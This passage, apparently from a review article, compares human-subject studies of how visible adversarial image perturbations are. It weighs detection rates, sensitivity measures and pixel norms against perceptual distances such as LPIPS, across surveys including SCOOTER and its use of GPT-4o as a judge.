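Participants had a higher detection rate without sample pictures than with them, but their false-alarm rate also almost doubled and d′ fell. Without samples, they were more suspicious of every picture and slightly worse at telling altered pictures from clean ones. Liu and colleagues take the higher detection rate as evidence against the common view that adversarial examples easily get past novices who don't know the dataset, but the lower d′ still supports a weaker form of that view.

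### Faint noise, patches and colour filters

The averages in the table combine different kinds of change. Participants spotted patches, such as squares and watermarks, 92.7% of the time when shown the original alongside and 89.0% of the time when shown sample pictures. They spotted a colour filter copied from Instagram 98.6% of the time when shown the original alongside, but only 33% to 39% of the time in the other two conditions. A filtered photograph differs plainly from its original but still looks like an ordinary photograph, which makes it non-suspicious but not indistinguishable in Gilmer and colleagues' terms.

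Noise that misleads a trained model was harder to see than patches. On average, people detected it 62.0% of the time with the original alongside and 49.4% of the time with sample pictures. After accounting for false alarms, d′ was about 1.9 and 1.1, respectively. Most of these attacks had a fixed budget of 8 brightness levels, which Liu and colleagues conclude is too large for noise to go unnoticed in practice.

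The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation, did much better. When participants saw its pictures next to the originals, they called them different only 23.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any attack in that condition. They called identical pairs different only 5.2% of the time, so they did notice a difference in some of the Carlini-Wagner pictures (d′ is about 0.9). Carlini and Wagner's judgement that such pictures are visually indistinguishable from the originals is therefore slightly too strong, at least for the pictures that Liu and colleagues made, which were much noisier than Carlini and Wagner's own ImageNet pictures.

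When participants had sample pictures instead of the original, they detected every attack less often except one of the patches, and no attack had a detection rate below 17.8%. The Carlini-Wagner rate in this condition must therefore have been between 17.8% and 23.3%. The false-alarm rate was 12.5%, so participants could barely tell the Carlini-Wagner pictures from clean ones.

DeepFool also searches for a small perturbation, but people noticed its noise more often. Liu and colleagues show its detection rate in a chart without stating the number, but it was above 28.5% when people saw the original alongside. An attack that warps the picture slightly instead of adding noise had a rate of 28.5%, the lowest after Carlini-Wagner's. One likely reason for DeepFool's higher rate is that it added far more noise to some pictures than to others. The mean squared change was around 5 in a typical picture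 but averaged 24.6 over all pictures.

### Picture size, content and suspicious originals

Participants found noise harder to see in ImageNet photographs, which are large and full of detail, than in small pictures with plain backgrounds. In computer-generated digits, they spotted most attacks at a high rate, whatever the type of change. Liu and colleagues report that most attacks, especially noise attacks, were very noticeable on clean backgrounds such as a blue sky or a white wall.

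The survey can't separate the effect of content from that of size. Liu and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs slightly, to 200 by 200 pixels, but enlarged the small pictures, along with the noise in them, to four times their original size.

Small pictures also raised more false alarms. The MNIST-M dataset places handwritten digits on patches cut from colour photographs, so its pictures look odd even before an attack. With no reference, participants called 48.8% of the clean MNIST-M pictures suspicious. With three sample pictures, the rate fell to 30.3%. For clean ImageNet photographs, it stayed below 5.5% in all three conditions. Suspicion may therefore explain much of a high detection rate on small, blurry pictures, whereas a high rate on ordinary photographs mostly reflects something people saw.

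Liu and colleagues also tested whether the size of a perturbation predicts how often people notice it. They ranked the attacks by each of 24 measures and compared the ranking with the ranking by detection rate. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation:

| Measure | Original alongside | Sample pictures | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
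| L-infinity norm | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| L0 norm | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.30 |

The L2 norm predicted detection well when people could compare the picture with its original. It was much less useful when they could not, because a large change such as a colour filter can still look natural. None of the 24 measures correlated strongly with detection in the sample-picture and no-reference conditions.

Among noise attacks alone, with sample pictures, the correlation was 0.75 for the L2 norm and 0.05 for L-infinity. The L-infinity correlation was low because most of the noise attacks shared the same L-infinity budget, and Carlini-Wagner had a larger L-infinity norm than those attacks although its noise was the hardest to see.

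Liu and colleagues first tried to recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They paid for 200 questionnaires at $0.50 each and accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. As a check, each questionnaire included two pairs of identical pictures and two pairs of completely different ones. The workers called about half of each kind "different", which is what random clicking would produce. Liu and colleagues gave up on the site, citing reports of bots and fraudulent workers. Without the check, they could have mistaken the random answers for a detection rate of 50%.

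### Bird photographs at 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels

Liu and colleagues compared many attacks, mostly at a single budget. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) surveyed 330 people to see how noticing depends on the budget. They were recruited through Prolific, another site for paid participants. The pictures were bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels.

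Before the test, participants saw a clean picture and one with noise of 8 levels. They then saw a second clean picture and one with noise of only 1 level, to show them that the difference can be hard to see. In the test, they judged 50 pictures one by one as perturbed or not. These were ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four altered, so 80% of the pictures were altered.

Participants did poorly at identifying pictures altered by 1 or 2 levels, and almost always missed the weakest noise. They identified most of the altered pictures at 4 levels and more than 80% at 8 levels.

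Interpreting these rates requires the false-alarm rate, meaning how often participants called clean pictures perturbed. Redgrave and Czajka plot it but don't give the number in their text. Their other results suggest that it was low. Participants almost always judged pictures with 1 level of noise to be clean, so they must have judged most clean pictures to be clean too, unless very faint noise makes a picture look cleaner. The 80% rate at 8 levels can't be explained by participants calling everything perturbed or clicking at random, since either would have given the same rate at every noise budget.

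### A survey with much lower detection rates

A more recent survey produced very different figures at the same budget. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, studied noise aimed at vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text and answer in words. Their participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean photographs in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups of participants:

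| L-infinity budget | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60% | 0.9 |
| 16 levels | 42% | 2% | 70% | 1.9 |

At 8 levels, Redgrave and Czajka's participants flagged more than four fifths of the altered pictures, whereas participants in this study flagged about a quarter. Even at 16 levels, they missed most of the altered pictures. They did better than chance at both budgets, so the noise was not invisible. They rarely called a picture altered unless they were fairly sure, which kept both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate low.

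This caution can account for part of the difference between the surveys, but the bird group must also have seen the noise better. Suppose both groups were equally good at seeing noise of 8 levels, with a d′ of 0.9, and the bird group was simply readier to answer "perturbed". To reach a detection rate of 80%, the bird group would also have had to call about 48% of clean pictures perturbed. It would then have flagged at least about half of the pictures with noise of 1 level, but in fact it almost always missed that noise.

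The amount of noise does not explain it either. The mean change in Zhao and colleagues' pictures was about 6 levels at a budget of 8, since an attack need not change every value by the full budget. At a budget of 16 the mean change was about 10 levels, more than any attack with a budget of 8 can produce, and participants still flagged only 42% of those pictures.

The pattern of the noise matters more. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16 levels. They told participants that exactly half of the pictures were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed ones. In fact all 40 were. The average share picked was bound to be 50%, so the test ranks the attacks against each other and gives no detection rate:

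| Attack | Mean change per value, in brightness levels | Share picked as perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 10 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 8 | 30% |

Zhao and colleagues used the M-Attack-V2 method in the survey with clean pictures. AnyAttack and SSA-CWA changed the pictures by almost the same amount, yet participants picked AnyAttack's pictures far more often. Some patterns are evidently easier to notice than others of the same strength. If the noise on the bird photographs had a more noticeable pattern, that could explain much of the gap between the surveys.

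The subjects of the photographs may also have contributed. Bird photographs often have a plain or blurred background, such as sky or water, and Liu and colleagues found that noise is easiest to see on such areas. Zhao and colleagues used more varied photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks.

Participants in the bird survey also had more practice. They saw an example at 8 levels before starting, while Zhao and colleagues mention no examples. They also saw each bird five times, once without noise, so an attentive participant could compare a grainy version with a smoother one from memory. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such comparisons have a limited effect. Showing the original alongside, instead of a few sample pictures, raised detection of the noise by 13 percentage points, whereas the two later surveys differ by more than 50.

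Resolution is hard to assess because neither description of the survey gives the size of the pictures on participants' screens. Sampling error looks too small to matter much. The bird survey had 330 participants, and the detection rate at 8 levels had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points across Zhao and colleagues' ten groups.

The most likely explanation is a combination of a different noise pattern, plainer backgrounds, more practice and less caution. Neither survey varied these factors separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. The visibility of noise at 8 levels, a budget many researchers use by default, therefore varies. Some researchers have become more careful about this. For example, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) does not claim that its noise at 8 levels is invisible, because close inspection reveals it in a minority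 of pictures.

### Noise close to the smallest amount that works

Most of the noise in these surveys was much stronger than the minimum needed to fool an ordinary model. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could see a perturbation much closer to that minimum. They had designed it to change the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex.

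The perturbation had an L2 norm of 1, which on a 224 by 224 colour picture is a typical change of about two thirds of a brightness level per value. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers saw two pictures for a tenth of a second each, with a grey screen for a tenth of a second in between, and then said whether the two were completely identical. Guo and colleagues balanced the order and the number of identical pairs so that guessing would give 50% correct answers. The workers were right 51% of the time.

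In every tenth trial the two pictures were obviously different, and the workers answered 97.4% of these correctly, so inattention doesn't explain this result. The quick presentation may explain part of it, since people are more likely to find a faint difference when they can study both pictures for several seconds.

The smallest perturbations that attacks have found for ordinary ImageNet models are even smaller. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed perturbations with a mean L2 norm of 0.32, about a third of the norm that Guo and colleagues' workers failed to notice. The comparison is approximate because the noise patterns differ.

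The results for bird photographs were similar. Redgrave and Czajka also measured how well their models withstood attacks. One network without adversarial training labelled 73.7% of clean pictures correctly, but only 0.15% under an attack with a budget of 1 level. Noise that people almost always missed was therefore enough to fool this network on nearly every picture.

For adversarially trained models, the minimum noise needed to fool them is often large enough for people to notice. After adversarial training against PGD, the same type of network labelled 34.6% of clean pictures correctly, 13.4% under attack with a budget of 4 levels, and 4.6% with a budget of 8. Of the pictures it labelled correctly when clean, it therefore still labelled about 39% correctly at 4 levels, the point at which most participants in the survey began to notice the noise, and about 13% at 8 levels.

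Other defences can have a similar effect. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) added a check to a CIFAR-10 model that tests whether features in the picture fit the predicted label. Changing the label alone took noise with a mean L2 norm of 0.31 (1.4 brightness levels per value), while changing it and passing the check took 5.31 (about 24 levels). Nanda and colleagues describe their examples of the stronger noise as clearly visible.

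### Hiding noise in textured regions

An attacker who needs more noise can try to put it where people are unlikely to see it. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, confined the noise to the busiest parts of a picture. Their method computes the entropy of the grey values around each pixel, which measures how varied those values are. Entropy is high in foliage or fur and low in a clear sky. The attack then changes only pixels whose surroundings have entropy above a set threshold.

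Thirty-five participants compared 240 pairs of pictures side by side, for five seconds each. Each of 80 ImageNet photographs appeared once next to an identical copy, once next to a version with ordinary noise all over it, and once next to a version with noise only in the textured regions. The two attacks that produced the noise continued until the network assigned 99% confidence to a chosen wrong label, which takes more noise than just changing the label.

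Participants almost always called the identical copies identical. They called fewer than half of the pictures with ordinary noise identical, but more than half of those with noise only in textured regions. The difference between the two attacks was large compared with the variation between participants.

In Göpfert and colleagues' survey, participants called pictures with the textured noise identical to the original significantly less often than they did real copies. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that people do not perceive the noise as a change from the original. Confining the noise made it harder to see, but not invisible.

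The method also conflicts with the aim of minimising the perturbation. With fewer pixels available, the attack needs more steps to reach the same certainty and changes each of those pixels more. The largest change to any one value may well be greater than with ordinary noise, even though people notice the noise less. An attack that minimises a norm treats a pixel of sky and a pixel of fur alike, so it won't necessarily find the least visible solution.

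### People who have not been told to look

In all of these surveys, the question told participants that some pictures might have been changed, a hint that people don't get when they come across an adversarial example in ordinary life. Surveys with other formats also gave this hint. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco et al., 2025) asked 127 people to rate how altered each picture seemed. The survey of face pictures in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) asked 26 volunteers which of two versions was perturbed.

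Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, tested people before and after giving them the hint. They used a different kind of alteration, the image-scaling attack. Many models accept pictures of only one size, so software shrinks each picture first, and some shrinking methods use only a fraction of the original pixels. An attacker can alter just those pixels so that, for example, the full-size picture shows a dog with scattered dots, but the shrunken version that reaches the model shows a cat.

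The 78 participants had experience in computing, mostly as students. Kelly and colleagues asked them to imagine that a model for telling cats from dogs was performing badly, and to rank the possible causes: the model, its settings, the training pictures, or no problem. Participants also saw some of the training pictures. Each picture shown contained an exaggerated version of the attack, with more visible dots than usual.

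On average, participants ranked the training pictures as the most likely cause. But when they explained their answers, only two of the 78 said someone had tampered with the pictures, and another five mentioned noise. The others gave reasons such as dogs that looked too much like cats or a biased sample.

Kelly and colleagues then explained the attack, including the dots it leaves behind, and showed participants seven new pictures, three of which were attacked. On average, participants marked 57.3% of the attacked pictures and 37.1% of the clean ones, a d′ of only 0.5. The explanation made people much more likely to suspect a picture, but they were still poor at telling attacked pictures from clean ones. Participants who had just learned that such attacks exist marked more of both the attacked and the clean pictures than those who already knew.

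The first part of the survey does not prove that 71 people missed the dots, because some may have seen them and taken them for poor picture quality, or thought them irrelevant to the question. Nartker and colleagues' experiment with the unexpected line showed that people who deny noticing something can still know where it was. In Kelly and colleagues' study, 48.7% of participants said afterwards that they had considered an attack, though hardly any had written so at the time. Hindsight probably inflated that figure, but some participants may have had the thought and not written it down.

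If people who know to look for noise, and have the original to compare, still can't find it, others are very unlikely to notice it in passing. The results for Carlini-Wagner pictures and for noise of 1 level are therefore good evidence that people usually don't notice the smallest perturbations for ordinary models. A high detection rate, such as the 80% for bird photographs at 8 levels, shows that the noise is visible to someone searching for it, but not how many people would notice it while using the picture for something else.

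Which of these matters depends on who is looking. Someone checking a dataset for tampering is much like Liu and colleagues' participants, because they have a reason to be suspicious and perhaps a clean copy to compare. An engineer wondering why a model performs badly is closer to Kelly and colleagues' participants before the explanation, and may look at the altered pictures but blame a different problem in the data.

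## Whether image-distance measures predict what people notice

In the surveys, people noticed some noise patterns far more easily than others of the same size, and a norm cannot predict this difference. If some other measure could predict what people notice, an attacker could minimise the noise's visibility directly, and researchers could check for visible noise without recruiting participants.

### Why equal distances can look unequal

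Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, draw on research into human vision to explain why the same change can be obvious in one place and hidden in another. When they changed a block of 3 by 3 pixels by 100 brightness levels, it stood out in a smooth area but was hard to find in a textured one. Texture also hid noise in Göpfert and colleagues' survey. The smallest visible change depends on background brightness too, and by the formula Liu, Zhao and colleagues use, it is 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. The eye is also more sensitive to green than to red, and least sensitive to blue. The perceived strength of a change grows with the logarithm of its physical strength, so each further increase adds less to what people see.

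Moving an object slightly causes the opposite problem, a large distance with little visible effect. If a white square of 100 by 100 pixels in the middle of a black picture of 224 by 224 pixels moves one pixel to the right, one column of 100 pixels turns black and another turns white. With three colour values per pixel, 600 values change by the full range. The L2 norm of the change is √600, or about 24.5, twice that of noise that changes every value by 8 levels. Few people would spot the move without the original to compare. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) names blurring and spatial changes as cases where the L2 distance does not match human vision.

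### Testing the norms against people's thresholds

Researchers seldom check whether the norm they use matches human perception. Sen and colleagues found that 27 of the 32 papers they reviewed used pixel norms. A fifth of those assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

Their own experiment measured just-noticeable differences for photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. They altered each photograph in ten ways. Two were noise patterns from attacks, the one-step gradient method and PGD, and the other eight were simple changes that ranged from altering a single red value to altering the whole picture. Participants strengthened each change step by step until they noticed it. The simple changes grew by one brightness level per step, and participants could give up on one if they still saw nothing at 128 levels.

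To catch inattentive participants, Sen and colleagues included four trials in which a picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. To pass, participants had to stop within two steps of that point in all four trials. Of 68 Mechanical Turk workers, 42 passed.

If a norm matches human vision, every change should become noticeable at the same distance from the original. Sen and colleagues found a way to test this for all p-norms at once. Suppose a simple change alters *s* values by *a* levels each. Its p-norm is then *a* × *s*^(1/p). Two changes that alter the same number of values should therefore become noticeable at the same *a*, whatever *p* is. They did not:

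| Picture | Change to 288 values | Median threshold, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red values of scattered pixels | 62 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | Red values of 288 scattered pixels | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 31 |

If the thresholds in each pair were equal, gaps this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 4,000 experiments. People noticed changes around the cat's eyes sooner, presumably because they look at the eyes.

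All p-norms also predict that altering more values makes a change visible sooner. For the panda, however, participants noticed a change to a square of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 6 levels and a change to the whole picture at a median of 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, measured how poorly each distance measure matches human perception. For each photograph, they divided the largest distance at which a change became noticeable by the smallest. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1. Besides norms, they tested three measures. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one picture's brightness values into the other's. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure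 in small windows. The third measure compares features in the final hidden layer of the neural network Inception V3.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 143 | 96 | 90 |
| 3-norm | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| L-infinity norm | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| SSIM (1 minus the score) | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features (L2 norm) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

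These ratios use the median threshold of the participants who didn't give up. Two of the ten changes altered only one red value, and about half the participants gave up on them, so the highest ratios may be inflated. Even without those two changes, the L2 norm is a poor predictor of what people notice. For the panda, the thresholds of 31 levels for 96 scattered pixels and 9.5 levels for the whole picture correspond to L2 norms of 526 and 4,920 brightness levels, a more than ninefold difference.

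The 3-norm, which attacks rarely use, best predicted what people notice overall, since its values at people's thresholds varied least. Its predictions were still off by a factor of more than ten.

### Two kinds of error

A poorly fitting measure can fail in two ways, and Sen and colleagues found both at the usual L-infinity budget of 8 levels. In the cat photograph, they changed a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels. Inception V3 labelled the cat a lynx once the change reached 20 levels, but people started to notice it only at 35. Changes between 20 and 35 levels therefore fooled the network without people noticing, even though they exceeded the budget. A defender who prepares only for attacks within the budget would miss them.

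For the panda photograph, by contrast, the budget is too high. People noticed a difference when noise from the one-step gradient method reached 4 levels, but the budget treats noise of up to 8 levels as invisible.

Changing the budget can't correct both errors. A budget below 4 levels would exclude the visible noise on the panda, but it would also exclude more of the changes to the cat that people miss. A budget of 35 levels would include more of those changes, but it would also include the visible noise on the panda.

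The experiment covered only three photographs. Thresholds would probably be higher for people who can't compare the image with the original, but the norms would not predict what people notice any better unless the thresholds for different changes also became more similar.

### LPIPS, a distance between network features

The distance between network features fit poorly in that experiment, even though these features respond to shapes and textures instead of single pixels. One likely reason is that attacks are designed to change such features. For the macaw, the feature distance at the threshold was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD noise, which Sen and colleagues had made to mislead Inception V3, the same network that supplied the features.

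LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which other researchers introduced in 2018, uses features from many layers of a network instead of only the last. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run both pictures through an image classifier and record the activations, the numbers that each layer outputs. At every position in the picture, a layer has one activation for each kind of feature it detects.
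2. Rescale the activations at each position so that their L2 norm is 1. This keeps the pattern of features and discards its overall strength.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join the numbers from all layers into one long list per picture, and take the L2 distance between the two lists.

The original version of LPIPS also weights the features to fit a set of human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out because it works well without them.

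To find out whether LPIPS predicts what people notice, they showed Mechanical Turk workers an original photograph and an altered version for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. The workers said whether the two were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs, which covered seven attacks at three budgets each:

| Attack | Called different, small budget | Medium | Large |
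|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise (2, 4 and 8 levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 noise | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Small shifts of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (limited by LPIPS) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (limited by LPIPS) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different. With L-infinity noise of 8 levels, they called 39% of pairs different, which falls between the results of the two surveys that differed sharply at this budget.

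Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance for each attack with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 with features from AlexNet, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Features from the deeper ResNet-50 did slightly worse. Even distances from an untrained network with random weights correlated better with people's answers than the L2 norm did.

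### Attacks that limit perceived difference

A measure that fits human vision better can replace the norm in an attack. PPGD and LPA, which Laidlaw and colleagues designed, are fixed-budget attacks with a limit on LPIPS. PPGD is a version of projected gradient descent that uses the LPIPS distance in place of a norm. LPA resembles the Carlini-Wagner attack. It maximises

(highest score of a wrong label − score of the right label) − λ × max(0, LPIPS distance − budget).

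The penalty is zero within the budget. If the result ends up outside it, LPA multiplies λ by ten and tries again.

The workers' judgements show that these attacks fool classifiers more often at a given level of visibility. L2 noise at the large budget fooled the classifier on 88.5% of pictures, and people called 51% of the pairs different. PPGD at its large budget succeeded on 91.8%, and people called only 25% different. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each attack was tested against a classifier trained to resist that attack.

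People noticed the changes in some of LPA's pictures, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe them as imperceptible. At the medium budget, which they used in their main ImageNet tests, people called 27% of the pairs different, over six times the rate for identical pairs.

Other attacks use hand-built measures. *GreedyFool* combines texture, background brightness, colour and perceived strength in one score. For each changed pixel, it divides the perceived strength of the change by the standard deviation of the surrounding values, which is high in textured areas, and sums the results for the three colours, giving green the most weight. The attack changes the pixels that lower the model's confidence most per unit of this score. Following a user study with 60 participants, *GreedyFool* concludes that the score hides noise better than existing pixel-based measures. It also criticises an earlier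 attack, which minimises perceptual colour distance, for ignoring texture and background brightness.

In *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images*, Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural (2021) use "just noticeable" for the point at which the model first changes its label, not the point at which a person notices the noise. Their attack follows the gradient in small steps and stops when the label changes. It penalises differences between neighbouring pixels as well as the L2 norm, which should keep the picture looking natural.

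Akan and colleagues judged their results by eye and by computed scores such as SSIM, which fitted people's thresholds poorly in Sen and colleagues' experiment. On ImageNet, the largest change to any pixel value in an image (the L-infinity norm) averaged 0.0002. Even if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that would be only 0.05 of one brightness level out of 256. Nobody would notice the change, but saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit file would remove it.

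### Unrestricted attacks

Some researchers have dropped limits on pixel distance. Their unrestricted attacks can change colour, texture or other content by any amount, but are meant to leave the result looking like an ordinary photograph. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) presents two such attacks. cAdv feeds a grey version of the picture to a network that adds colour, and adjusts the colour hints that guide this network until the classifier makes a mistake. tAdv adds texture from another picture.

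Bhattad and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers an altered picture and its original together for three seconds and asked which was the real one, so guessing would give 50%. These are the rates for the most convincing version of each attack:

| Attack | Altered picture chosen as real |
|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 49.7% |
| cAdv | 47.6% |
| tAdv | 43.3% |

The 598 workers could hardly tell the cAdv pictures from the originals, although the colour changes were large. They did no better than guessing on the Carlini-Wagner pictures, which fits the low detection rates for minimum-norm noise in the surveys. But a worker could see that two pictures differed and still not know which was real. Careless answers would also push every rate towards 50%, and the only check Bhattad and colleagues mention is dropping workers who finished in under 30 seconds.

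### SCOOTER: six unrestricted attacks and 346 participants

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a later study with stricter checks, gave a very different result. It tested cAdv and five other unrestricted attacks in six separate experiments. Participants were recruited through Prolific and first had to pass tests for colour blindness and for understanding the task. Further checks during the experiment caught people who weren't paying attention. Of 599 people invited, 346 provided usable answers.

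Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 pictures altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The two kinds were mixed together, and participants usually could not compare an altered picture with its original.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether people fail to notice an attack. An ordinary significance test can't show this, since it may find no difference between the ratings of real and altered pictures only because there were too few participants. An equivalence test assumes instead that the two average ratings differ by more than a set margin. An attack passes only if the data rule out both that real pictures score higher by more than the margin and that altered pictures do.

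They set the margin at 0.2 points because, in simulations that repeatedly drew 50 of their participants at random, the average rating of real pictures differed from its usual value by up to about 0.2. A smaller gap could therefore be due to chance.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap | GPT-4o's average, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (shifts all colours) | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | −0.91 |
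| cAdv (recolours regions) | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | −1.41 |
| NCF (recolours regions) | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack (image generator) | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP (image generator) | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| ACA (image generator) | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | −0.63 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failing doesn't by itself prove that people noticed the changes, but even the smallest of the six gaps, 1.11 points, is more than five times the margin. Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack, which also failed, with a gap of 1.01.

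When the alterations were subtle, participants were also less sure about the real photographs. In the AdvPP experiment they gave them an average rating of only 0.59 and took about 8 seconds per picture, compared with about 6 in the colour experiments.

Workers in Bhattad and colleagues' study chose cAdv's pictures as real almost half the time, but participants in SCOOTER rated them close to "definitely modified". The main reason for the difference is probably the classifier. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, while SCOOTER used an adversarially trained one and pictures that it labelled correctly with high confidence, so fooling it presumably took stronger colours. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this explanation and add that papers on attacks may show their most flattering examples. Better screening and more viewing time may also have helped SCOOTER's participants. Each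 of them also saw 50 pictures from the same attack, enough to learn what to look for.

### GPT-4o as a substitute for participants

A full SCOOTER experiment costs about $293 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as a cheaper judge. It rated one picture at a time, following the same instructions, and cost at most $4.90 per attack.

GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs and negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the pictures from each of four attacks. It gave negative ratings to only 61% of the pictures from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP, the other two attacks. On average, it rated AdvPP's pictures as probably real, while people leaned towards "modified". A negative rating from GPT-4o is therefore good evidence that people will notice an attack, but they may also notice attacks that it rates positively. Newer models may do better.

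A combined score from eight automatic measures did worse still. Most of the eight use the common method of comparing a whole set of altered pictures with a set of real ones. NCF came first on the combined score and AdvPP and ACA came last, although people had found NCF the easiest to spot and AdvPP the hardest.

### Why 0.94 and 0.3 can both be right

Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 measures, LPIPS among them, that compare a single altered picture with its original. For each attack, they correlated every measure with the average rating of each picture. The last column gives the result for whichever measure did best:

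| Attack | Ratings per picture | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 8.8 | 0.46 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.27 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | 0.17 |
| NCF | 1.7 | 0.15 |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.14 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.10 |

TOPIQ, another distance based on network features, was the most consistent measure, but it exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. LPIPS can't have done better than the figures in the table, which are far below the 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues reported.

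The two results answer different questions. The 0.94 compares averages, each from about 130 pairs of pictures that share an attack and a budget. The correlations in SCOOTER compare single pictures from the same attack. A measure can do very well on averages and fail completely on single pictures, as an invented example shows. Each of three attacks produces four pictures, which cover every combination of two distances and two rates of noticing:

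| Attack | Distances | Share who notice | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0% or 20% | 0.2 and 10% |
| Medium | 0.4 or 0.6 | 30% or 50% | 0.5 and 40% |
| Strong | 0.7 or 0.9 | 60% or 80% | 0.8 and 70% |

The three averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. Within any one attack the correlation is 0, because the noise is no more noticeable in pictures with the larger distance. Laidlaw and colleagues tested each attack at three strengths, and almost any sensible measure will be higher for the stronger versions, which are easier to see. SCOOTER used each attack at a single setting, so differences in strength within an attack cannot improve a measure's predictions.

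Having few ratings per picture also lowers SCOOTER's correlations. If two people's ratings of the same picture correlate at 0.3, a measure that perfectly matched a large crowd's average rating would correlate at only about 0.68 with the average of two ratings, and at 0.90 with the average of ten. This could partly explain the low correlations for NCF, ACA and DiffAttack. It can't explain the low correlations for AdvPP, where each picture had about ten ratings and the best correlation was still 0.10, unless people hardly agreed about those pictures.

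The participants' tasks also differed. Laidlaw and colleagues' workers compared each picture with its original, as LPIPS does. SCOOTER's participants judged whether a picture looked real without seeing the original. A picture can be far from its original and still look real. In the survey of 20 attacks, the L2 norm predicted detection much better when people had the original alongside.

LPIPS is therefore useful for choosing budgets at which different attacks are about equally noticeable on average, but people may still notice the change in a particular picture with a low score. Even the averages depend on how an attack uses its budget. With the same medium LPIPS budget, people called 9% of PPGD's pairs different and 27% of LPA's. This may be partly because PPGD doesn't use its whole budget. LPA may also find changes that people notice but that get low LPIPS scores, which is a risk for any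 attack that minimises an imperfect measure.

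## Surveys of whether people still recognise the subject

Researchers test whether people still recognise the subject of an altered picture by asking them to name what it shows. Most of these surveys used very small pictures, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or CIFAR-10 pictures of 32 by 32.

### Handwritten digits

One of the earliest surveys tested the saliency-map attack, which changes pixels in pairs until the classifier's label changes. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk and asked them whether each picture was a digit and, if so, which one.

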